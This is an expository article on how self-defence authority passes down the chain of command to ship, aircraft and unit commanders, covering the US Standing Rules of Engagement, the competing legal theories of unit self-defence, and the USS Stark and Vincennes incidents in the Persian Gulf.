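# Self-defence authority delegated to commanders of crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, and human control over the decision to fire

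## Who may open fire in self-defence: the chain of command and the basic terms

Delegated self-defence authority is permission, given in advance, for the commander of a ship, aircraft, vehicle or other military unit to use force against an attack without asking a superior. Armed forces grant it because an attack can be over before a superior answers. For example, a frigate is patrolling in peacetime off the coast of an unfriendly country when its radar picks up an aircraft 50 nautical miles away, heading for the ship at 450 knots and not answering the radio. If the aircraft carries anti-ship missiles with a range of 20 nautical miles, it could be close enough to fire in four minutes. An airliner on a scheduled route might look much the same on the screen. The captain has those four minutes to identify the aircraft, warn it off and decide whether to shoot.

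### How long the captain has

If the aircraft fires, the ship has much less time. A subsonic missile at 600 knots, about nine-tenths of the speed of sound, covers ten nautical miles a minute, so a ship that first detects it at 20 nautical miles has two minutes until impact. That range is realistic for a missile that skims the sea, because the curve of the earth hides it until then. For a radar 30 metres above the water and a missile flying at 10 metres, the horizon is about 19 nautical miles away.

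The crew cannot spend all of the two minutes deciding. This example assumes, in round numbers, that the ship's interceptor missile averages 1,200 knots and that the captain wants to destroy the incoming missile no closer than five nautical miles. The incoming missile reaches that point 90 seconds after detection and the interceptor takes 15 seconds to get there, so the last useful launch is at 75 seconds. A careful captain would want time for a second shot if the first misses, a practice air defenders call shoot-look-shoot. If the crew takes ten seconds to judge the result of the first shot, that shot has to meet the missile at 65 seconds, about nine miles out, and leave the ship at about 37 seconds. By then the crew has to have noticed the contact, recognised it as a missile and ordered the launch. On the same assumptions, a missile at two and a half times the speed of sound covers the 20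 miles in 44 seconds, and the crew gets a single shot, which it has to take within about 18 seconds.

Phillips (1993), in *Rules of Engagement*, a thesis for the US Army's school for military lawyers, argued that political leaders have to set out beforehand what they expect, because no government can count on instant contact with a particular unit and weapons fly too fast for a unit to wait for high-level permission. His argument is stronger for the missile than for the aircraft. Four minutes might be enough to call a force commander who is already watching the same radar picture, and governments sometimes keep a decision at that level.

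### From the government to the firing key

Rules of engagement are the orders in which a government sets out those expectations by stating when, where, against whom and how its forces may use force. Most are secret, so the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers a public list of rules that any country can adapt. One entry permits force "up to and including deadly force" in defence of the unit, with a blank for exceptions. Such rules are guidance in some countries and commands in others.

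In the United States the chain begins with the President and the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary approves the standing rules and issues additions for a particular theatre or mission through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of the US Army's 2020 handbook for its lawyers. The combatant commander (the general or admiral responsible for a region) and the force commanders below can also add to the rules. A subordinate who makes the Secretary's rules stricter must report it up the chain. In the scheme of Cole and colleagues, a commander may narrow the rules but cannot authorise anyone to exceed them. A superior may also "retain" a rule, which then has no effect until a named commander activates it.

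Air defence has its own line of delegation because several ships, aircraft and ground batteries may be able to shoot at the same target. The joint force commander holds engagement authority, the power to decide on an engagement, and may delegate it under *JP 3-01*, the US joint doctrine for air and missile defence. This authority passes to an area air defence commander, then to regional or sector commanders, and, under the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), sometimes as far as a radar control centre on the ground. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory, recommends delegating engagement authority to the lowest practical level and describes self-defence as inherent in every weapon control procedure. A unit with no authority over the surrounding airspace may therefore defend itself, though not necessarily its neighbours.

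The chain has three more links aboard the frigate. The captain has to sleep, and so passes authority to a watch officer, whom the US Navy calls the tactical action officer and the Australian navy the principal warfare officer. This officer works in the combat information centre, the room where the crew combines sensor reports and directs the weapons. The captain's standing instructions set out when the watch officer may fire without calling the captain first. The watch officer gives the order to a weapon operator, who presses the key. Everyone in the room sees the aircraft only as a symbol with a height, a speed and a course, and a label that a person or a program has attached to it.

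A commander who delegates authority keeps the responsibility. The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations, which the U.S. Marine Corps (2022) issues jointly with the Navy and the Coast Guard, makes the unit commander responsible for how the unit defends itself, so the commander may also limit how individual members defend themselves. If a watch officer shoots down an airliner, the officer has to answer for the shot, and the captain, even if asleep at the time, has to answer for the choice of that officer, the training and the standing instructions.

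### What justifies a shot, and how much force

In unit self-defence, a ship, aircraft or other unit defends itself and nearby friendly forces. National self-defence, by contrast, is a state's decision to use force against an attack on the nation, and governments reserve that decision for the highest level. A captain who fires on an attacking aircraft is exercising unit self-defence, not taking the country to war, although firing may lead to war.

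A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and it is usually easy to recognise, as when a missile is in the air. Hostile intent, the threat of imminent force, is harder to recognise because the commander has to judge it before anyone has fired. Cole and colleagues say it requires both the capability and the intention to attack, and that the commander's belief must be reasonable on the facts known at the time. Possible signs include flying an attack profile, closing to weapon-release range, passing targeting information and illuminating the ship with radar. They warn that no checklist is conclusive, and suggest testing a doubtful contact by calling it on the radio, firing warning shots, changing course to see whether it follows, or illuminating it with fire-control radar, which is used to guide weapons.

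Radar illumination is thus both a sign of hostile intent and a way to test for it. A pilot who detects the frigate's fire-control radar has the same reason for alarm as a captain who detects the pilot's. Waters, a captain in the Australian navy, also points out that an adversary may be reading the same signs in the tense period before any fighting.

Setting the threshold for hostile intent too low or too high gets people killed, at least on land. An investigator quoted in Gaston (2017) called American troops' use of hostile intent a main cause of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. The narrower reading common in Europe left soldiers less able to respond to ambiguous threats, and one British soldier told Gaston it meant more of them being killed.

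Once there is a hostile act or hostile intent, force used in self-defence must still be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary when the alternatives have failed, do not exist or would not protect the unit. Proportionality limits the nature, intensity, scope and duration of the force to what a decisive response requires. The frigate may shoot the aircraft down, and may use a different kind of weapon from the attacker's. Bombing the aircraft's home airfield the next day would not be unit self-defence. If the aircraft turns away and the threat ends, the frigate may no longer fire in self-defence. The law of war has a separate rule, also called proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

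Lawyers usually trace both limits to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded proof of a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". That description easily fits the situation of a captain with 37 seconds, but a captain with four minutes has some time to deliberate and has to use it.

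Countries disagree about whether a superior can take away a commander's right of self-defence. American unit commanders always keep it, while Australian doctrine allows orders to modify it. Waters describes a hypothetical Australian frigate under attack from a rebel-flown jet. The jet's missile has missed, and the jet is returning with its fire-control radar on and ignoring warnings. An Australian corporal under comparable attack could shoot back regardless of orders, but the frigate's captain would first have to know what the rules of engagement allowed. Waters, who wants the policy changed, recalls that when he was an instructor, trainee warfare officers tended to take the first hit and then request wider rules.

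Part of the disagreement is about where the right comes from. The United Nations Charter recognises self-defence by states against armed attack and does not mention ships or platoons. Yoram Dinstein, a leading scholar of the law of war, treats a unit's response as national self-defence on a small scale. The State Department lawyer Trumbull, in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*, objects that states would then have to report every such action to the Security Council. More seriously, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that minor clashes fall below the threshold of an armed attack, so on Dinstein's view a ship under minor attack might have no right to fire back. Trumbull instead bases the right on customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding. This basis fits better with how armed forces write their rules.

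### Enemies already declared hostile

So far, the aircraft's conduct has been the only reason to shoot at it. In a war, the competent authority may also declare a whole force hostile. Troops may then attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. The Army chapter *Rules of Engagement* describes this as a shift in the basis for firing from conduct to status. The frigate's captain must still identify the aircraft as part of the hostile force, but no longer has to work out what it is about to do.

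According to the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), imprecise American rules have led many soldiers, commanders and military lawyers to believe mistakenly that self-defence is the legal ground for using force in armed conflict generally. Self-defence requires an imminent threat, but an attack on a lawful enemy target does not, so a commander who calls every attack self-defence may end up stretching the meaning of "imminent".

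### Identifying the aircraft

IFF (identification friend or foe) is the quickest aid in identifying an aircraft. The ship transmits a coded radio query and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply in a secure military code is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence, since the aircraft may be an enemy, a civilian without military equipment, or a friend whose transponder is broken or wrongly set. Crews therefore combine IFF with other evidence. *JP 3-01* distinguishes positive identification, which relies on physical characteristics such as appearance, emissions and IFF replies, from procedural identification, which relies on the aircraft's position, its path and whether it follows the rules for that airspace.

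How sure a crew must be depends on which of three weapons control orders is in force. The second and third differ in practice only in how crews must treat an unidentified aircraft.

| Order | What the unit may fire at | An unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only attackers, in self-defence, or targets a superior orders it to engage | Protected unless it shows hostile intent or a superior orders the shot |
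| Weapons tight | Targets identified as hostile | Protected unless it shows hostile intent |
| Weapons free | Anything not identified as friendly | A permitted target |

Weapons free makes sense where commanders are confident that only the enemy is flying, but in a busy air corridor it would endanger any airliner with a faulty transponder.

### Approving a shot and stopping one

Superiors can supervise these decisions in two ways. Under what *JP 3-01* calls centralized control, the higher headquarters assigns each target to a unit. Under decentralized control, the normal mode, it monitors units and steps in only to distribute fire properly or to protect friendly aircraft. Navies have a similar practice called command by negation, in which the subordinate acts and reports, and the superior intervenes only to forbid an action. If a unit loses all contact with its superiors, its commander takes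 full responsibility for its weapons. This is called "autonomous operation", an old air-defence term unrelated to machine autonomy.

If a senior person must approve each shot and they hesitate, or the radio link drops, nobody fires and the ship may be hit. If they can only veto a shot, the same hesitation or lost link lets it go ahead, perhaps at an airliner. A force commander also needs time to use a veto. If the watch officer announces the first shot at 30 seconds and launches at 37, the commander has seven seconds to notice, understand and object.

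When officers use command by negation, at least one of them has judged the contact before the weapon fires, even if the superior stays silent. In an automatic engagement mode, a weapon system fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless someone intervenes, so the operator with the veto may be the only person who judges that particular target.

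## The United States Standing Rules of Engagement

The American rules on self-defence are in CJCSI 3121.01B, an instruction that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issued on 13 June 2005 with the Secretary of Defense's approval. Their core provisions are unclassified. The Department of Defense (2023) released the rest of the instruction, with the classified passages blacked out, in response to a Freedom of Information request.

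The Standing Rules of Engagement apply outside US territory and territorial waters, and to the defence of the United States by air and sea. A companion set, the Standing Rules for the Use of Force, covers most other work inside the country and guard duty on military bases. Under the Standing Rules of Engagement, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or must first approve it. Under the companion rules, a commander needs approval from the Secretary of Defense for any weapon or tactic that those rules do not already allow.

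*Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (Corn, 2016) traces the rules to a 1981 document for the Navy. It was meant to protect aircraft carriers from a surprise Soviet attack while keeping any one captain from turning a minor provocation into a world war. A 1986 version covered all the armed forces, and the Joint Chiefs revised it in 1988 after the USS Stark and USS Vincennes incidents in the Persian Gulf. The rules took their present title in 1994, and new versions followed in 2000 and 2005.

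In 2016, Corn, an Army lawyer who worked on a further revision, described it as still pending. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) still listed the 2005 text as the latest. The 2023 release is weaker evidence that the 2005 text has not been replaced, because the requester may have asked for that version by name and a successor could be secret.

### The commander's right and duty

Under the instruction, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A captain who could have protected the ship but did nothing has therefore failed in a duty. Fulfilling that duty does not always require firing, since turning away or warning off the attacker may protect the ship just as well.

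A unit can be as small as a single aircraft. For example, an American pilot who bombed Canadian soldiers at Tarnak Farm in Afghanistan in 2002 claimed self-defence.

The right of self-defence includes defending other American forces nearby, and American forces keep it when they serve under a foreign commander. If the Secretary orders it, they follow the multinational force's rules for the mission. If those rules appear to conflict with the American right of self-defence, commanders refer the question up the American chain of command and follow American rules until it is resolved. Commanders may not interpret an international agreement, such as a treaty on bases, as limiting the right.

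### Hostile acts, hostile intent and the meaning of "imminent"

The definition of a hostile act covers attacks on the ship and also force that directly prevents or hinders the mission of American forces, including the recovery of personnel or vital government property. If a foreign crew used force to keep the frigate's boats away from a downed American pilot, that would be a hostile act even if nobody fired at the frigate. A threat to use force for that purpose counts as hostile intent.

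These definitions have broadened since 1981, when hostile intent meant a threat of imminent force by a foreign force against the United States or its forces. The 1986 version added threats by terrorists and threats to citizens and their property, and the 2000 version added threats to the mission. Corn objects that the mission clause could lead troops to use more force than American or international law allows, because somebody can obstruct a mission without endangering anyone's life.

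The 2005 text was the first to define "imminent". Forces at any level of command may decide whether a threat is imminent, but they must assess all the facts and circumstances known to American forces at the time. The definition ends with the sentence "Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." Before then, according to Corn, most readers understood the word as strictly as the *Caroline* letters, which limited self-defence to immediate threats. He links the change to the 2002 National Security Strategy, in which President George W. Bush's administration claimed a wider right to act before an enemy attacked. Corn thinks it wrong to give a platoon or a single soldier that latitude, whatever its merits for a government deciding on war.

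For the captain watching an aircraft at 50 nautical miles, the wider definition means that there is no need to wait until the aircraft is in a position to fire. It does not excuse the captain from working out what the aircraft is. The enclosure on air operations lists matters to consider before using force against an aircraft:

- the difficulty of identifying it, by eye or electronically
- the presence of civilian aircraft, and their special protection under international law
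- the need to give defectors safe passage
- the chance that the crew is lost or in distress
- the chance that it is an unmanned aircraft
- the chance that hijackers control it, or that nobody does

Where possible, an aircraft should intercept an unidentified one to look at it, but a frigate without air cover does not have this option. The intercepting pilot must take care not to startle the people on the unidentified aircraft.

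The department blacked out most of the signs of hostile intent listed in the maritime and air enclosures, but left in the caution, also given by Cole and colleagues, that no list is conclusive. The enclosure on tailoring the rules to a mission contains a similar warning that rules of engagement guide commanders' decisions but "can never substitute for their sound judgment". This is good evidence that the drafters meant a person to exercise judgement and not only apply a set of criteria. However, the released rules of engagement do not mention weapons that can fire automatically, which the Pentagon covers in a separate directive on autonomous weapons.

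### Warning and pursuit

When time and circumstances permit, American forces should warn a force that is attacking or threatening them and give it a chance to withdraw or stop. A frigate's captain may have time to radio an approaching aircraft but cannot warn off a missile. The rules set no minimum number of warnings or length of time to wait for an answer.

Self-defence includes pursuit, but only while the other side continues to commit hostile acts or show hostile intent. If a boat fires at the frigate, speeds away and then turns for another run, the captain may chase and sink it, but may not sink it as punishment once the crew has given up the attack. Similarly, during an evacuation of civilians, commanders may pursue an attacker only if it remains a threat to American people or property.

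American warships have a duty to repress piracy in international waters, where the captain's right of self-defence extends to ships of any flag under pirate attack. If the pirates flee into another country's territorial sea, the captain should make every effort to get that country's consent before following them.

### Decisions above the captain's level

A captain's authority to protect the frigate does not extend to everyone nearby. Only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise collective self-defence, which the instruction defines as the defence of designated foreign forces, or of designated foreign nationals and their property. An American captain may therefore have no authority to stop an aircraft attacking an allied frigate a few miles away, even when able to do so. Governments can address this in advance, and Trumbull notes that rules for a multinational force sometimes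 extend unit self-defence to the other members.

| Decision | Who may take it under the released text |
|---|---|
| Defend the unit and other US forces nearby | The unit commander |
| Limit self-defence by individual members of the unit | The unit commander |
| Defend designated foreign forces or civilians | The President or the Secretary of Defense |
| Approve operations to intercept shipping | The Secretary of Defense, within the department |
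| Exercise national self-defence | A unit commander, on conditions that remain secret |
| Declare a force hostile | An "appropriate authority" that the text leaves unnamed |

The power to declare a force hostile is the most consequential of these, because it lets troops attack that force on sight. The instruction refers readers to a paragraph on who holds this power, but the Department of Defense blacked it out. Outsiders can therefore tell that not every commander has the power, but not how far down the chain of command it extends.

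### Adding and removing restrictions

Commanders adapt the standing rules to a mission through supplemental measures, which are numbered permissions and restrictions. Measures 001 to 099 need the Secretary of Defense's approval. The Secretary delegates approval of measures 100 to 199 to the combatant commanders but may withdraw that authority. Lower commanders may use measures numbered 200 and above unless a superior has withheld them. Most of the list remains secret, but the sample messages at the end of the document show how it works.

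In one sample, two American allies, Yellow and Purple, are fighting over their border. The US regional command orders its forces to stay neutral and uses measure 257 to keep them at least 50 nautical miles from either coast. When the fighting dies down, the command lifts that restriction. A third country, Orange, may try to restart the conflict, so the command adds measures 249 and 288, which tell American forces to keep Orange's forces in sight and to warn them off. They must do this by "all means short of armed force". In another sample, a task force commander worried about crime requests measure 110 so that the force can use riot-control agents, such as pepper spray, to protect personnel and facilities.

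Measures like these mainly govern force used to carry out a mission. If an Orange ship opened fire while the frigate was warning it off, the captain could still fire back, because the limit on armed force applies to the mission and not to unit self-defence. But a restriction can affect how much danger the ship is in. A captain ordered to stay close to Orange's ships has less time to react to an attack than one who can keep 50 miles away.

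### Why individual sailors may have to hold their fire

Supplemental measures may limit only one form of self-defence, individual self-defence by members of a unit. The 2005 rules treat this as part of unit self-defence whenever people are acting as part of a unit, and let the unit commander restrict it. On the frigate, a dozen sailors may be standing at machine guns as an unknown boat approaches. If each sailor could decide separately that the boat was a threat, one firing nervously might lead all the others to fire, and the captain, who is accountable for the decision, would lose control of it.

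During work on the 1994 rules, the Army and Marine Corps wanted a provision on individual self-defence, but the Navy resisted, arguing that it fights only as units. The drafters put individual self-defence in the glossary, as an element of unit self-defence. The 2000 rules made it an inherent right of each person, and the 2005 rules made it part of unit self-defence again.

Some military lawyers consider any such limit unlawful. Bolgiano and his co-authors, whom Corn quotes, hold that the country has a moral and legal obligation to protect the right of self-defence of the people it sends into danger. They can point to the 1983 vehicle bombing of the barracks in Beirut, which killed 241 American servicemen. A Defense Department commission found that the mission statement and the rules of engagement had contributed to a mindset that left the force less ready for such an attack. Corn accepts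 the moral obligation but denies the legal one. He argues that service members use force on the state's behalf and within a chain of command, so their superiors may decide how much risk a mission justifies.

The rules allow unit commanders to limit self-defence by "members of their unit", a phrase that clearly covers sailors at machine guns. They do not expressly allow an admiral in charge of several ships to limit the captains' right to defend those ships, and the word "always" suggests that the admiral has no such power.

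### Where the right comes from

Suppose the frigate is in international waters in peacetime when a lone boat opens fire on it with a machine gun. The captain cannot tell whether the boat's crew are another country's sailors under orders, sailors acting on their own or smugglers. The standing rules allow the captain to fire back in all three cases while the attack continues, because the gunfire is a hostile act. Lawyers disagree about the source of that right, and the answer affects what the government may do next and whether it could have ordered the captain to hold fire.

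If Dinstein is right that the captain exercises the state's own right under Article 51 of the UN Charter, the machine-gun fire must amount to an armed attack on the United States. Hans Hosang, a legal scholar whom Trumbull also discusses, similarly describes unit self-defence as the tactical level of the state's right.

The most helpful precedent for the captain is a remark by the International Court of Justice in *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case Iran brought over American attacks on its platforms in the Gulf. The court did not rule out that mining a single military vessel might be enough to trigger the right of self-defence. But a machine gun, unlike a mine, almost certainly cannot sink a frigate. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitration body, found in 2005 that local border clashes between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even when people die. States and courts also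 disagree about whether a group that no state controls can commit an armed attack at all, which matters if the crew are smugglers.

The United States avoids the problem of scale by treating "use of force" and "armed attack" as the same thing, with no threshold of gravity between them. William Taft, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argued that the gravity of an attack may affect how much force the victim can use, but not whether the victim has a right of self-defence. If that is correct, Dinstein's view allows the captain to fire. A burst of gunfire from a small boat would also be an armed attack on the United States, which American allies could cite as grounds for joining in its defence.

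The customary right that Trumbull defends avoids this result. In his example, a drunken soldier fires one shot across a border at a barracks. The soldiers there may respond, although nobody would sensibly call the shot an attack on their country. Likewise, the frigate may fire at the boat regardless of who is on board or how slight the danger to the United States is. This right only lets the frigate stop the boat, while states acting in national self-defence have claimed the right to use force much more widely. After the 1998 bombings of two American embassies, for example, the United States struck a factory in Sudan that had played no part in them, on the ground that al-Qaeda was using it to make chemical weapons.

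The evidence for this customary right is uneven. The best evidence is United Nations practice. In 1964 the Secretary-General allowed peacekeepers in Cyprus to use force in self-defence and left the decision to "the commander on the spot". The UN is not a state, so it has no national right of self-defence to delegate to its troops. The treaties that Trumbull cites are less persuasive, because the United States is a party to nearly all of them and may have insisted on its own policy. He also relies on a sentence in the 2000 American rules that distinguished national self-defence from the commander's right, but the unclassified part of the 2005 rules has no such sentence. Corn calls the evidence "underwhelming and incomplete", especially for the claim that commanders have a duty to defend their units.

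Corn would start from the fact that the sailors are agents of the state. Killing is normally a crime, but the defence of public authority may justify a killing by a public official if the official had authority to protect some public interest, the need to protect it arose, and the force was necessary and reasonable in relation to the harm. The gunner on the frigate would probably meet these conditions, whether the people in the boat were sailors or smugglers.

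The case of First Lieutenant Michael Behenna shows where such authority ends. In Iraq he took a detainee to a remote spot for an unauthorised interrogation, pointed a pistol at him and shot him dead. He testified that the man had thrown a piece of concrete and lunged for the pistol. A court martial convicted him in 2009, and an appeal court held that he had forfeited the right to self-defence by unlawfully assaulting the detainee. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction, arguing that no one in a combat zone should lose that right merely because their conduct was unauthorised. In Corn's view, Behenna had stopped acting for the state and so could not rely on its authority.

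Public authority explains why the frigate's gunner is not a murderer. It is less useful if the boat belongs to another navy and that navy's government protests, because the dispute is then between two states. Corn partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that an attack on a Navy ship can reasonably count as an attack on the nation because of what the ship is and how much force is needed to harm it. His objection to the Charter theory is much stronger for an infantry platoon guarding food from bandits. An attack on the frigate with a machine gun that can barely dent it falls somewhere between these two cases.

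Under all of these theories, the captain could usually fire back, at least on the American reading of the Charter. The theories differ more over whether Washington, fearing a war, could order the captain not to shoot at any boat. If the right belongs to the state, the state may choose not to use it. South Korea made such a choice in 2010, after a North Korean torpedo sank one of its warships and killed 46 sailors, although by then its government had time to deliberate. Trumbull argues that the right must belong to the unit, because many states say orders cannot limit unit self-defence, which means the government cannot withhold it. Corn replies that an absolute duty to fire back could take the decision to start a war away from the government. In his view, the captain has the right because the Secretary's rules grant it, and a later Secretary could withdraw it.

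### What other armed forces allow superiors to restrict

The handbook by Cole and colleagues starts from the premise that individuals and units everywhere have a right to defend themselves against an attack or imminent attack. It allows for more national differences than the American rules do, and notes that not all countries consider unit self-defence an obligation. Trumbull treats the handbook as representative of several countries' rules because its drafters came from the American, British, Canadian and Australian forces, but these countries are a narrow group of close allies. The IIHL, the Sanremo institute that published the handbook, says in the preface that secrecy often makes it hard for armed forces to share their experience of writing rules.

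Australia seems to have changed its position. An Australian manual that a naval lawyer cited in 1998 called the commander's discretion to act in unit self-defence a "non-derogable right", meaning that orders could not take it away, but the doctrine that Waters describes allows orders to modify it. An Australian frigate in a task group with an American one might therefore have to hold its fire under attack, while the American frigate remained free to defend itself. The American frigate could not fire to defend the Australian one without collective self-defence authority or common rules that extend to allies.

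Like the American rules, the rules for a NATO mission do not limit the right of individuals and units to defend themselves, according to NATO's legal handbook. But NATO's definition of "imminent" requires the need to defend to be "manifest, instant, and overwhelming", which leaves much less room for acting early than the American wording.

NATO makes up for this with separate permissions to attack. In Afghanistan, rules 421 to 424 allowed commanders to target people who had shown hostile intent or committed hostile acts but posed no imminent threat. Under the American rules, "hostile intent" means an imminent threat, so the term had two meanings. American troops worked under both sets of rules, and according to Corn, some used the looser meaning when they claimed self-defence.

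### Attacks in the name of self-defence

Corn's clearest example is the second battle of Fallujah, in Iraq in 2004. Commanders told the Marines that no force had been declared hostile and that they could fire only in self-defence. But the rules also stated that anyone openly carrying weapons in the area was demonstrating a hostile act or hostile intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary, and could be attacked. In practice, this let the Marines shoot a whole class of people on sight, much as if commanders had declared that class hostile.

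The need to ask permission for other attacks seems to be part of the reason. One officer told Corn that units in Afghanistan frequently justified strikes as self-defence under a broad reading of hostile intent, instead of asking higher headquarters for authority under rule 421. Some units practised "baited self-defence", drawing insurgents out in order to claim self-defence. Troops could also carry the habit to other missions. An Army captain reported that soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division brought an overly aggressive idea of self-defence from Afghanistan when they arrived in Haiti in 2010 to help with disaster relief.

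Corn himself thinks that the law of war would have justified the vast majority of these attacks on other grounds, which partly answers this criticism. He also thinks that the Fallujah rules were meant to protect civilians in a city where insurgents hid among them. A single test based on conduct is also easier to teach than several bodies of law, and a soldier at a checkpoint may have only seconds to apply it. But the civilian casualties in Gaston's account give reason to doubt that troops always applied the test narrowly.

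In their Lieber Institute article, the officers John Cherry and Michael Rizzotti worry about the opposite mistake. In 2007 the US command in Iraq issued more than 150,000 troops a card that listed only hostile acts and hostile intent as grounds for firing. A soldier who took the card as a complete statement of the law might let a gunman go because he had just left a firefight, even though the law of war would allow the soldier to shoot him as a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. Cherry and Rizzotti accept that such caution might make sense in a counterinsurgency, provided that commanders present it as a policy choice and do not imply that the law requires it.

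A frigate in peacetime has no enemy whom it may attack on sight, so the captain can rarely confuse the two grounds for firing.

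## USS Stark and USS Vincennes in the Persian Gulf, 1987 and 1988

The captains of the American frigate USS Stark and cruiser USS Vincennes both had authority to shoot first in self-defence. On 17 May 1987 the crew of the Stark watched an Iraqi fighter approach and did not fire at it. The fighter's missiles killed 37 of the crew. On 3 July 1988 the captain of the Vincennes fired at what he took to be an Iranian fighter and shot down an airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

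Iraq and Iran had been at war since 1980. From 1984 both also attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, Iraq mostly from the air and Iran increasingly from small boats. In 1987 the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag. The United States was not at war with either country, so its captains had to judge each aircraft by what it did.

### The attack on the Stark

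Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's investigation and reconstructed the evening from testimony and radio recordings. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a censored copy of his report. *Stark Report*, an article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, adds several ranges and names.

The Stark was on patrol in international waters. At about 8 pm an American radar aircraft reported an Iraqi Mirage F-1 flying south over the Gulf, and the destroyer USS Coontz relayed its position every few minutes. The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, stopped at the combat information centre at 8.15 and told the watch officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch it closely. At 8.55 Brindel asked from the bridge why the ship's own radar did not show the aircraft. An operator changed the range setting and found it 70 nautical miles away, but Brindel had left for his cabin by then and nobody told him it had been found.

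At 9.02 a sailor told Moncrief that the aircraft would pass within four miles of the ship. A minute later, with the Mirage 43 miles away, the same sailor asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and Moncrief told him to wait. At 9.05 the Mirage turned towards the Stark. Nobody in the room noticed until 9.07, at about the time the pilot fired his first Exocet missile from 22.5 miles. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, but the crew took it for a ship or boat.

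Moncrief now ordered a radio warning and sent for the captain, who was not on the bridge and did not answer the telephone in his cabin. The ensign who made those calls also had to operate the weapons control console, and had to ask the ship's second-in-command, who was sitting at it, to move. The second-in-command had come in on routine business and had not asked about the aircraft. The pilot fired his second missile at 9.08. The first missile hit at 9.09, about two minutes after launch, and the second hit less than half a minute later. The first did not explode, but it carried burning fuel deeper into the ship, and Sharp judged it the more damaging.

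### Weapons that nobody had switched on

The Stark did not fire a weapon or launch a decoy. Its Phalanx, a gun that can shoot down missiles automatically, stayed on standby throughout the attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet at 8.50 without telling Moncrief. The crew armed the launchers for chaff, metal strips that confuse a missile's radar, only seconds before the first hit. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the operator of the ship's electronic sensors had silenced the incoming-missile alarm because it went off too often. Brindel thought he had set a higher state of readiness than the one his watch officer was following.

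An automatic radar tracker on the Stark was out of order, and the ship's Phalanx had intermittently failed one of its tests. The missiles also came in near the edge of the arc that the Phalanx could cover, so it might have missed them even in automatic mode unless the ship turned, which it did not do.

Three days earlier, the crew of the Coontz had prepared to defend their ship without firing. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship. He may have meant no harm from the start, but the crew would have been ready for an attack.

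### What the Stark's orders allowed

The orders in force that night gave a commander the right and responsibility to protect the ship against an attack or an imminent threat of one. Crews were to ask an unidentified aircraft to identify itself, repeat the request and then escalate the warnings. The orders also included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp concluded that these rules were sufficient for the Stark to defend itself before the first hit.

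According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, having authority to fire is different from being expected to use it. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and had hit 40 ships, none of them American. American radar operators called these aircraft "strike support" and did not class them as hostile. Staff officers had warned the Stark in February that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Shooting down an aircraft from a country that the U.S. government was quietly helping would have been a serious embarrassment. These circumstances make Moncrief's reluctance to fire understandable, but they are a poor excuse for his delay in sending a radio warning, because a warning would not have caused that embarrassment.

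Sharp's board found that Brindel "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and had let the air-defence team's readiness disintegrate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, the board recommended courts martial for Brindel and Moncrief, but the Navy dropped the idea after they accepted responsibility. The paper's *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, gave them letters of reprimand instead. Moncrief resigned, and Brindel retired at a lower rank. Officials said the lower rank would cost Brindel more than $100,000 in pension over his lifetime, according to the paper's *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed*.

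Brindel blamed the ship's radars and electronics, which he said had not worked as advertised. He may have been right that they failed to detect the missiles in time. But his crew tracked the aircraft continuously for eight minutes before the first hit, so faulty equipment does not explain why they sent no warning for most of that time. In an interview summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted*, he also complained that the investigators had not looked high enough up the chain of command. Sharp's report does concentrate on the ship, and the head of the Navy wrote in his endorsement that others were examining the command structure separately.

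### How the Gulf rules changed

After the attack, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described them in his endorsement of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report on the Vincennes, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The rules clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent. They stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and people.

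The new orders mainly added emphasis, since the old ones had already said much the same. The Stark's crew had lacked that emphasis, and every captain who came to the Gulf afterwards knew what had happened to Brindel. Fogarty listed the attack on the Stark among the reasons for the decision to fire on the airliner.

In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice telling pilots in the region to listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves to American warships. Failing to answer, or flying in a threatening way, could put them at risk. Few airlines changed their routes.

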